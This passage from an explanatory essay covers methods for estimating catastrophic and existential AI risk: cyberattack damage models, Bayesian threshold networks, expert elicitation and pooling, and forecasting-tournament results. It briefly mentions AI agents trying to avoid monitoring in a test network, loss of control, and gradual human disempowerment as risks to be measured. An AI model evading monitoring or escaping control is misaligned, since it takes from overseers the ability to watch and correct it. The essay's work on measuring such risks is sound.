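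The framework's final report card combines the estimates from all the scenarios, and its totals could be too high for two reasons. First, the categories deliberately overlap so that assessors miss fewer hazards, but an assessor who adds up the scenarios without removing duplicates will count some events twice. Second, when assessors disagree, they are supposed to compare their reasoning and choose the highest reasonable estimate. That rule is sensible when the main worry is missing a danger, but it means the result is not directly comparable with the median answer in a survey.

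Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over precision, saying they would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. They published the framework as an early version of a spreadsheet that its first users were still testing, so it had no record of accuracy.

### From a benchmark score to an estimate of damage

AI companies regularly publish benchmark scores, which measure how well a model does on a fixed set of tasks. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, stress that these scores are inputs to a risk model, not estimates of risk. A reader cannot infer from a high score on hacking exercises how many criminals will use the model, whom they will attack or how good the victims' defences are.

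SaferAI has published a method for filling this gap, and Jackson and colleagues compare it with a rival approach. The modeller chooses a scenario with a type of attacker, target and method of attack, and estimates the yearly damage without the AI model, using historical data where possible. Experts then judge how the AI model would change each number in that estimate. In SaferAI's work on cyberattacks, AI can increase the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes, the chance of success at each step, or the damage.

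In a hypothetical ransomware attack, criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. A new AI model solves 60% of the exercises in a hacking benchmark, up from 20% for its predecessor. The numbers below are invented.

| Parameter | Without the new model | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 130 |
| Attacks per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 30% | 40% |
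| Chance of then reaching the important files | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then locking them | 40% | 50% |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected damage per year | $120 million | $468 million |

No parameter rises by more than half, yet the expected damage almost quadruples.

Experts have to make several judgements, such as choosing ransomware over other scenarios and filling gaps in the first column where companies have kept attacks secret. The step from the benchmark to the second column requires the most judgement, because no formula converts "60% of exercises solved" into "a 40% chance of getting into a company's network". SaferAI has tried using language models in place of experts, since few people know both AI and the relevant field. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the estimates then come from the same kind of system whose risk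 is in question.

The experts give ranges as well as single figures. A computer picks a value for each parameter from its range, calculates the damage, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a range for the result. Most current risk models pick each value independently. Jackson and colleagues consider this rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

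The estimated risk can depend heavily on whether the simulation draws the new model's effect once or separately for each step. Suppose the experts think the model is equally likely to help a lot, so that each of an attack's three steps succeeds 60% of the time, or hardly at all, so that each succeeds 20% of the time. If the simulation draws separately for each step, the average chance of a successful attack is 6.4%. If it draws once for all three, the average is 11.2%, and the chance that more than a fifth of attacks succeed rises from one in eight to one in two.

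### A network for deciding when to act

A regulator may care less about expected damage than about whether a risk has crossed a limit. Krystal Jackson, Deepika Raman and four colleagues proposed using a Bayesian network to assess this in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). If the estimated probability of serious harm exceeded a preset limit, it would trigger a response such as an audit or a pause in deployment.

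The ransomware scenario could be modeled as a small network of this kind. Suppose that before the benchmark test, experts see a 20% chance that the new model is dangerously good at hacking. They give a dangerous model a 90% chance of scoring at least 60% on the benchmark, and a harmless one a 30% chance. They put the chance that the year's damage exceeds $1 billion at 10% if the model is dangerous and 1% if it is not. Before the test, the overall chance of such damage is therefore 2.8%. The model's score of 60% meets the threshold, which raises the probability that it is dangerous to 43% and the chance of such damage to 4.9%. If the limit is 4%, the regulator orders an audit.

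The network can also include defences. If companies use the same AI model to repair their software, and this cuts the 10% to 5%, the final figure falls to 2.7% without an audit.

But experts supplied all of these probabilities. If they had thought a harmless model would reach 60% half the time, because the benchmark was easy, the final figure would have been 3.8%, just under the limit, so a single disputable judgement about the benchmark would have decided whether there was an audit. The regulator could publish how much each probability would have to change to reverse the decision, so that a company or a critic could dispute the ones that mattered.

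SaferAI's method is better for showing which step of an attack a safeguard should block, while the network is better for representing dependence and taking in new evidence. However, a standard Bayesian network cannot contain a loop, such as attackers and defenders adapting to each other. As with possible-worlds models, experts also have to supply more probabilities the more the variables affect one another.

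### Where the nuclear approach breaks down

In a paper that grew out of a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, Jackson and colleagues explain why the assumptions that work tolerably well for reactors often fail for general-purpose AI. A reactor has a fixed purpose and a limited number of ways to fail, while people can give a general-purpose system almost any task. The environment also changes during the accident, because an attack may last for weeks while attackers and defenders adapt.

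Wisakanto and colleagues write that engineers can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, transformers and transmission lines, but that modern AI systems do not divide easily into such parts. An AI system might also fail in ways its designers never considered. The researchers compare assessing an AI system to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

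Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probabilistic estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. AI developers cannot yet offer comparable guarantees, because a system's behaviour comes from training on data and they cannot fully explain how it works. The argument that an AI system is safe therefore has to rely more on its risk model than the argument for a reactor does, although the AI risk model's inputs are worse.

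Workshop participants thought that many current methods give a lower bound on risk, because they add up only the scenarios modelers chose to include. A lower bound can be good enough for choosing between safeguards. One model may estimate yearly damage at $100 million and another at $1 billion, but both may show that better passwords would prevent more of it than staff training would. However, a regulator needs an upper bound to certify that a system is safe, and no list of selected scenarios can provide one.

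Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. If the models' results differ, the reasons may show which assumptions matter most. Similar results would be reassuring only if the models did not all rely on the same experts and benchmarks.

The workshop did not settle how to show that these risk models are accurate. The usual test is to compare predictions with outcomes, but the catastrophes have not happened, and the models are supposed to help prevent them. Researchers can still test some of the parts. In the ransomware scenario, they could give novices access to the new AI model, ask them to break into a practice network, and compare their success with that of novices working without it. If access raised the success rate from 30% to 70%, the 40% in the table would look far too low, at least for beginners. The experiment would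 not measure how many criminal groups there are or how they choose their victims.

Researchers can also vary the inputs to see which judgements most affect the result, but a model whose result barely changes can still be wrong. Historical data may become less useful with time, because once most attackers use AI, nobody will be able to observe how much damage they would have done without it. Participants generally wanted modellers to update their models when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable system, and not only on fixed dates. They did not agree on how often to update, or on how much validation a model needs before a regulator can rely on it.

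### Adding catastrophes to the list

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts face a more basic problem than missing probabilities. Frank Knight worried about events whose probabilities are unknown, but many possible AI catastrophes have not occurred to any analyst. People also tend to assume that the worst possible event would resemble the worst one that has already happened.

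Under one proposal, a group would write detailed stories of catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each is and how much it would cost. The groups would repeat this regularly, and decision-makers would receive a summary. The proposal gives the example of an exercise from the American government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which in 2024 asked insurers to imagine a car bomb exploding on a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, spreading radioactive caesium across part of the city, and to estimate their losses.

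The basic insurance formula shows why the length of the list matters. If losses do not depend on how often events occur, then for each kind of event:

expected loss per year = expected events per year × average loss per event

Suppose AI has caused two serious accidents a year, costing $50 million each on average. An analyst who relies on this record will expect losses of $100 million a year. A writer then describes a failure that brings down several countries' payment systems, and underwriters estimate that it would cost $100 billion and has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year. This adds $500 million to the expected annual loss, so the record alone left out five-sixths of the total.

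With a probability of 1 in 20,000, though, the new scenario would add only $5 million. The Atlanta exercise gives little help in estimating this probability, because the insurers were told to assume that the bomb had gone off. They had to estimate the damage to known buildings and the medical costs of workers nearby, for which they had relevant experience. Carpenter and colleagues are asking underwriters to estimate the probability as well, which is harder, and to do so for events with even less precedent.

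Separating the two groups should at least stop writers from rating their own stories. Carpenter and colleagues argue that it could also reduce undue pessimism, because turning a vague fear into a detailed story can show that it depends on something very unlikely. Their proposal is weaker for existential risk because insurance deals in financial losses. An underwriter can estimate the cost of a week without electronic payments, but has no special knowledge of what would make a society unable to recover.

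### Reaching a catastrophe and failing to recover

Many published pathways end before the question of recovery arises. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes one in which an AI model has dangerous biological knowledge, somebody releases a biological weapon, and many people are injured or die. This pathway leads to a global catastrophe, but a further argument is needed to show that it would lead to an existential one.

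Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make this distinction central and give no numerical probability of extinction. They point out that an argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would fail everywhere. They treat permanent disempowerment separately, because people could gradually lose control of their future without a disaster first.

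We can write the distinction as:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(C) × P(N | C) + P(G)

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and humanity would fail to recover in 5% of those cases. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance of an existential outcome without such a catastrophe, such as gradual disempowerment. The total existential risk is then 2.5%. Food stores and protected copies of technical knowledge might halve the chance that recovery fails, but this would lower the total only to 2.25%, because they would not reduce the risk of existential outcomes that occur without a catastrophe.

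Reporting the 10% as an estimate of existential risk would overstate the risk by a factor of four, while multiplying 10% by 5% and stopping there would understate it by a factor of five. The chance of recovery also has to be specific to the kind of catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the same institutions and infrastructure may be needed both to prevent a disaster and to recover from it, so a disaster that overwhelmed them would leave less to rebuild with. Estimates of the probability of N based on past recoveries from smaller disasters could therefore be too low.

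SaferAI's models estimate financial damage from cyberattacks, so they cover a small part of the path to existential catastrophe. They are the most fully developed quantitative models described here, but they do not estimate the probability of such a catastrophe, and adding up their results for many kinds of crime would not produce that estimate.

### What the law requires and what developers report

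Lawmakers have begun to require risk assessments before researchers have agreed how to do them. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and developers can show that they comply by following its voluntary Code of Practice. The Code covers four kinds of systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It calls for risk modelling, defined in a passage quoted by Chin as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" to harm. It also calls for estimates of how likely and severe the harm is, given as numbers or verbal ratings. Developers must use "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues say that the Code does not define these and that experts have not agreed on them.

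California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, and summaries of their assessments when they release a new frontier model. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers certain single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Human extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people as the 50-person threshold. A developer can therefore comply with SB 53 without estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe.

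AI developers can report risk as a word rather than a probability. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), the safety report that accompanies the model, rates the risk from misalignment as "low". Misalignment here means that the model pursues goals its developers did not intend. One reader might take "low" to mean a chance of 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000. Either chance could be acceptable if the harm is a damaged computer network, but most people would find a 1 in 100 chance of human extinction alarming.

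A verbal rating can still be an honest way to report weak evidence, and it is better than an invented decimal. Wisakanto and colleagues' bands are a compromise that would let a developer state the harm, the period and a range of odds, and list the assumptions behind them. Some workshop participants thought that developers should produce the basic risk models, because they know their systems best, and that outside evaluators should then challenge those models using independent information. A company that sells a model has an interest in rating it as safe. Outsiders would benefit from knowing in advance which test results would make the company change "low" to "moderate", and what it would then do differently.

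## How expert judgement is elicited and tested

Experts disagree about what verbal ratings of risk mean. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan describes a test in which senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency gave the lowest probability they would call "likely", and their answers spanned four orders of magnitude. Numbers remove this ambiguity, and other people can check them against events. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for obtaining, testing and combining experts' quantitative judgements. Most AI risk models depend on such judgements for their inputs, so the way modellers obtain them matters a great deal.

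### Scoring forecasts

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about 70 of them. But good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be rainy.

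The Brier score also takes into account how well a forecaster separates the wet days from the dry ones:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities someone gives and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance that a company releases a new AI model this year, 70% that a court case ends, and 20% that a law passes. Only the model release happens. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, so the Brier score is 0.18. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

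Scores are much less helpful for very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten unrelated disasters a 0.1% chance and another gives each a 1% chance. If none of them happens, both have almost perfect scores. The first forecaster gave this result a 99% probability and the second gave it 90%, so it favours the first by a factor of only 1.1. To favour the first by a factor of 20, we would need about 330 comparable cases without a disaster. Their Brier scores would barely differ even over a very long record. If 1% is correct, the first forecaster is wrong by a factor of ten, but their expected scores are 0.00998 and 0.0099 respectively.

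A single event is also a poor test of larger probabilities, because one outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, discusses H5N1 bird flu, which did not cause the pandemic many people feared. An expert who had put the chance of a pandemic at 70% should have been surprised, but the forecast was still defensible.

### Biases in judging rare events

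People tend to be too sure of their answers. In a common experiment, they give a range that they are 98% confident contains an unknown quantity. About 2% of the true values should fall outside these ranges, but in typical experiments 20% to 45% do. Morgan cites 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions as clear evidence of overconfidence. Physicists have made the same mistake with the speed of light. For more than two decades, the stated range around the recommended value did not include today's best measurement.

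Memorable examples also distort people's judgement, a bias called availability. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman read people lists of names in which either the men or the women were more famous. About four in five wrongly thought the sex with the more famous names was more numerous. Availability could raise estimates of AI risk, because films provide vivid examples of machines taking over, or lower them, because nobody can remember a real case.

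In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. People started from an irrelevant number and didn't move far enough from it, a bias known as anchoring. A survey that mentions someone else's 10% estimate of AI risk could have the same effect.

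Splitting an event into parts can also change its estimated probability. Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students for the chance that a random death in the United States had an unnatural cause. The average answer was 32%. Other students estimated accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes separately, and these figures added up to 53%. The true figure was about 8%. A survey that asks separately about extinction from AI-designed pathogens, AI-controlled weapons and loss of control may therefore get a higher total than one that asks about extinction from AI. According to Beard and colleagues, Sandberg and Bostrom warned that this "unpacking" bias had probably affected their 2008 survey.

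Leaving possibilities off a list can also distort judgements. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed participants a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. With the full tree, participants attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". When they removed several major branches from the tree, that figure should have risen to about 47% to cover the missing causes, but it rose only to about 14%. Experts who see a short list of AI scenarios may similarly give too little weight to the scenarios missing from it.

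A good interviewer can reduce some of these biases. In Morgan's example, a colleague who has often driven to the airport says the drive takes 45 minutes at most. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute drive that made him miss a flight, and raises his maximum to 65. Morgan asks for the extremes first and the best estimate last, so that it doesn't become an anchor. He also likes to bring a junior researcher who has just reviewed the literature and can point out any study that conflicts with an expert's answer. Sometimes the expert has forgotten the study, but more often they can explain why they distrust it.

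### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to give more weight to experts who are good at judging their own uncertainty. The experts first answer calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For example, experts in a study of food-borne illness had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested in 2016 contained salmonella (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*).

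Each expert answers with three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. An expert who answers 50, 180 and 600 thinks there is a 5% chance that the true number is 50 or lower, a 50% chance that it is 180 or lower, and a 95% chance that it is 600 or lower. The true number was 200, which falls between this expert's second and third numbers.

Over many questions, 5% of the true values should fall below an expert's lowest number, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above the highest. As Cooke explains in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, the analyst measures how far the actual shares depart from these:

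D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

Here N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true values that fall in interval i, and pᵢ is the share expected if the expert is perfectly calibrated. The calibration score is the approximate probability that such an expert would get a D at least this large by chance. The table shows two invented experts who answer ten questions.

| | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | Calibration score |
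|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Vera | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Tom | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Tom's ranges are too narrow, so the truth falls outside them six times out of ten. But narrow ranges are useful when they contain the truth, so each expert also gets an information score for how concentrated their answers are. Halving the width of a range roughly doubles this score. An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score. If Tom's information score is twice Vera's, she still gets about 230 times his weight. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined answer the best score. The analyst then uses the weights to combine the experts' answers to the real questions.

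### Evidence for the weights, and doubts about them

Cooke and colleagues analysed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered a total of 580 calibration questions. Only 140 of the experts passed a conventional statistical test of calibration at the 5% level, though most studies had at least one who did.

To test the weights fairly, researchers calculated them from about 80% of the calibration questions in each study and scored the result on the rest. Answers combined with these weights beat equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies. If weighting made no difference, the chance of so many wins would be less than one in five million. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and calibration was slightly worse than with equal weights.

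Researchers also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck. For each panel, they randomly swapped answers between members to create 1,000 scrambled panels, then compared these with the real one. If luck were the only cause, the real panel's average calibration should have ranked in the top 5% in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. This is strong evidence that some experts are persistently better than others at answering such questions.

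An expert's weight can depend heavily on which calibration questions are used. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, the researchers recalculated the weights using different sets of 13 questions. Eight experts got some weight from at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%. Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests support the method but don't validate any particular set of weights.

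Hanea, McBride and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, describe a continuing disagreement about whether weighting experts by performance is better than weighting them equally. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found little empirical evidence for almost any choice of elicitation method, and favours people who know the subject over people trained in probability. But an AI researcher could understand training methods very well and still give poor uncertainty ranges.

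### Delphi and IDEA

Other procedures try to improve the judgements before anyone combines them. In the Delphi technique, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts read an anonymous summary between rounds that includes everyone's reasons, and anyone with an extreme answer has to justify it. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, but Beard and colleagues warn that people may still move towards the group to avoid causing trouble. A narrower spread of answers in the last round does not by itself mean that they are more accurate.

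In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate"), experts research the question, discuss their differences directly and then submit final estimates anonymously, without having to agree. The discussion might reveal that two experts differ only because one of them counts permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe. They could then answer the same question, whereas averaging alone would have combined answers to two different questions.

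Discussion can also make experts less certain, as it did in *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks*, a study of threats to bays in New Zealand. This may well be an improvement, since experts are usually overconfident.

### How pooling changes the answer

Suppose three experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The table shows several ways to pool these estimates into one figure, and what happens if one expert changes their answer.

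| Pooling rule | Original estimates | If the 20% becomes 40% | If the 0.1% becomes 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0% | 13.7% | 7.0% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 1.9% | 0.14% |

The mean of the experts' estimates is appropriate if one expert has the right probability and each is equally likely to be that person. It depends almost entirely on the highest estimate. If any other expert lowers their estimate a thousandfold, the mean hardly changes.

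The median of a group of experts' estimates doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest are. This is sensible if the experts make independent errors that are as likely to be too high as too low, or if one of them might be a crank. But if one expert gives a much higher estimate, such as 20%, because they know about a real danger that the others have missed, taking the median discards that information.

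To find the geometric mean of odds, we convert each probability to odds, multiply the three together and take the cube root. This gives a tenfold difference between low estimates the same weight as a tenfold difference between high ones. Another advantage is that if new evidence triples all three experts' odds, the pooled odds also triple, while the odds implied by the mean probability rise by a factor of only 2.4. But using this rule means assuming that an extremely low estimate reflects real knowledge, and a single answer of 0% makes the result zero.

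Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can also mislead. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which both experts think is very unlikely to contain the true value. Cooke and colleagues recommend instead averaging the probabilities that experts assign across the whole scale. On the ground beef question, the average of 48 experts' middle estimates was 533, but when the researchers combined the experts' full distributions, the median was close to the true value of 200.

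Pooling experts' estimates for each step of an argument separately can also give a misleading total. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence, and the chance that it would then cause extinction. Their answers are 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 50% and 50%. The median for each step is 50%, which implies a 25% chance of extinction. But the experts' own totals are 9%, 9% and 25%, with a median of 9%. A survey should therefore calculate each person's total before pooling the results.

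Morgan generally prefers to show the range of expert opinion rather than combine it. If experts have different theories of how something works, the pooled estimate may not represent what any of them thinks. In the example above, nobody believes the risk is 7%. A regulator might learn more from asking why one expert's estimate is 200 times another's.

### Experts who reject the question

Sometimes experts won't give a usable probability. When David Manheim interviewed infectious-disease specialists, they at first denied that a natural disease could ever kill a billion people. If he had recorded just one such answer as 0% and pooled the estimates using the geometric mean of odds, the group's estimate would have been zero.

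Beard and colleagues report that these specialists were not used to thinking in probabilities. Even after Manheim had changed nearly all their minds, they refused to let him quote them, because they thought even discussing such extreme events could damage their reputations. AI researchers may have similar worries, or may work for companies that would dislike a high estimate, so letting them answer anonymously would help.

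An interviewer who challenges experts can also steer their answers. Manheim (2018) argues in *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk* that the probability of very large natural pandemics is more uncertain than earlier analyses suggest, so he had his own views on the subject. A fair interviewer would ask experts who call extinction by AI impossible to explain what would always prevent it, and those who call it certain to explain why every attempt to prevent it would fail.

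### Who counts as an expert

*Improving the Reliability of Judgements* defines an expert broadly, as anyone sufficiently familiar with the subject. For AI catastrophe, that could include machine learning researchers, security specialists, historians and people who study existential risk full time. Morgan says a panel should include all the major perspectives in a field but need not represent them in proportion to how many experts hold them.

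This advice is hard to combine with simple averaging. Suppose people who work on existential risk give an average estimate of 20%, and other AI researchers give 1%. A panel with 16 of the first group and four of the second has a mean of 16.2%. With four of the first group and 16 of the second, the mean is 4.8%. The choice of panel can therefore more than triple the result, even if nobody's estimate changes.

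Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* that the field of existential risk is "decidedly elitist", because its members don't represent the general population and yet influence decisions. They trace much of its funding to a few technology billionaires and its most influential ideas to an unusual set of moral views. People who think the risk is negligible are also unlikely to make a career of studying it, so a panel drawn from the field would probably give higher estimates than a broader one.

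The field's estimates may still be right. Cremer and Kemp themselves say that a moral view can be unrepresentative without being false, and the same is true of a forecast. People who have studied a danger for years may have good reasons to worry about it. A broader panel would be most useful for finding missing scenarios and unstated assumptions. It could also help decide which outcomes to count as existential catastrophes, since AI expertise gives nobody special authority on questions of value.

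### When elicitation is the wrong tool

Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, warns against using elicitation as a cheap substitute for research. Analysts should use it only when even the best available research will leave people knowing too little to decide in time. For example, a company that wants to know how often its AI agents try to avoid monitoring in a test network should run the test rather than ask a panel of experts.

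Decisions about AI may often meet this condition, because governments cannot wait until researchers understand systems that don't exist yet. But Morgan also thinks that elicitation makes sense only if somebody has predictive expertise. He is more confident that such expertise exists for questions that depend on empirical science and well-tested models than for questions that depend on how people and societies behave. Many routes to an AI catastrophe depend on what companies, voters and armed forces will do over several decades, which even people who know a lot about these subjects may be unable to predict.

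Nobody can directly test expertise in existential risk, because no calibration question resembles an existential catastrophe. Researchers have to infer skill from other tasks, such as predicting AI progress over the next year, but Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to tell how success at these relates to success over the long term. They report that even superforecasters, who are selected for unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, did much worse on events more than 12 months away. Touzet and colleagues want AI risk modellers to use structured elicitation with calibration, but say researchers still need to develop better methods of calibrated judgement.

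Track records are even less useful for judging estimates of very unlikely events. An expert might do very well on 50 questions about AI to which she gave probabilities between 20% and 80%. Her record would be a good reason to trust her the next time she gives a probability of 60%, but it would be very little help in judging whether her 1% for existential catastrophe should be 0.1%. A panel could publish each member's record on short-term questions next to their estimate of existential risk, and let readers decide how much the record should affect their trust in the estimate.

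## What forecasting studies show about estimates of AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, offered experts and superforecasters prizes for persuading each other. It had 169 participants: 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and 89 superforecasters. (Rose Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with the institute, swaps the two totals, but its own table shows answers from 88 superforecasters.) According to *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the results, the organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the groups to converge on good predictions, but the groups did not converge.

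### Rewarding forecasts about 2100

Participants went through four stages. They first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams, and the two groups exchanged arguments only in the later stages. They also wrote explanations of their forecasts, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

Tournaments cannot easily reward accurate forecasts about 2100, because the answer is decades away and nobody could check it if humanity had gone extinct. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. For questions about years after 2030, the tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would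 say, and those who predicted the others most accurately got the highest scores. Someone who believed the risk was 10% but expected the typical superforecaster to say 0.5% could report both numbers honestly.

In both groups, people with higher reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though the experts' figure comes from only five people. Hadshar also reports that the superforecasters did better at reciprocal scoring because they were better at predicting one another, and that they are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts together. Their scores could reflect this familiarity rather than insight into the future.

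### What the groups estimated

The table gives the median forecasts for AI.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

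The AI experts' estimate of the risk by 2100 is about six times the superforecasters' for the lesser catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. Neither question covers permanent disempowerment that leaves most people alive.

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also gives median estimates from the same tournament for the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, which were 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. Quoting these figures as estimates of AI risk doubles the experts' estimate of that risk and more than doubles the superforecasters'.

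The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. However, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. This suggests that part of the disagreement comes from different general views of how fragile the world is, which arguments about AI in particular would not change.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They think this would be puzzling if the participants were careful Bayesians, but less so if the participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their beliefs and had little prospect of being proved wrong. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated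 other people's long-range estimates.

The first observation is weak evidence of bias, because anyone who thinks the danger begins once AI systems far surpass humans would reasonably give a low estimate for 2030 and a high one for 2100. Overestimating other people's concern is stronger evidence of bias, though it could also come from spending time mostly with people who are concerned.

The format may also have helped keep the groups apart. In comments on the announcement, participants mentioned declining effort, teams that became attached to their own views, and the difficulty of settling complicated questions in a written thread. If these were the main obstacles, longer conversations between fewer people should have brought the groups closer, and the institute later tried this.

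### The forecasts that people can already check

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

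Both groups also underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the other group. The table shows the probability each group had given to the result that occurred. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
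|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for an Olympiad gold medal had been 2035, and the experts' 2030.

If the four results were independent, we could multiply the four ratios between the columns, and together the results would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a factor of about 65. But the results probably share a cause, since the same improvements in language models could have raised every score. If we treat the four results as a single surprise, the factor is only between two and four.

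The experts' advantage may come from a general tendency to expect fast change, rather than from anything specific to AI. On climate technology, experts also expected faster change than superforecasters did, and this made them less accurate. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Different specialists answered the two sets of questions, but this pattern would arise if people tend to overrate the pace of change in their own field and AI happened to move faster than almost anyone expected.

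### From short-run accuracy to long-run risk

The superforecasters may also have underestimated the risk of extinction, though this does not necessarily follow. Their own answers suggest how much expecting more advanced AI could change their estimates. Among the 78 who answered a further survey after the tournament, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225%. When asked to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy to a similar extent, would exist by 2070, they gave a median chance of extinction by 2100 of 1%. The corresponding figures for just over 20 AI experts were 2% and 6%.

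Even if the superforecasters became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, their estimate would still be half of what the experts estimated without that assumption. If AGI arrived well before 2070, there would be more time for things to go wrong, which could raise the superforecasters' estimate further. But the groups mainly disagree about what happens after AGI arrives, and mathematics scores don't show which group is right about that.

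A more direct approach compares individuals' accuracy with their estimates of existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of several long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-run accuracy is therefore not a good reason to prefer the estimates of either the worried or the unworried participants.

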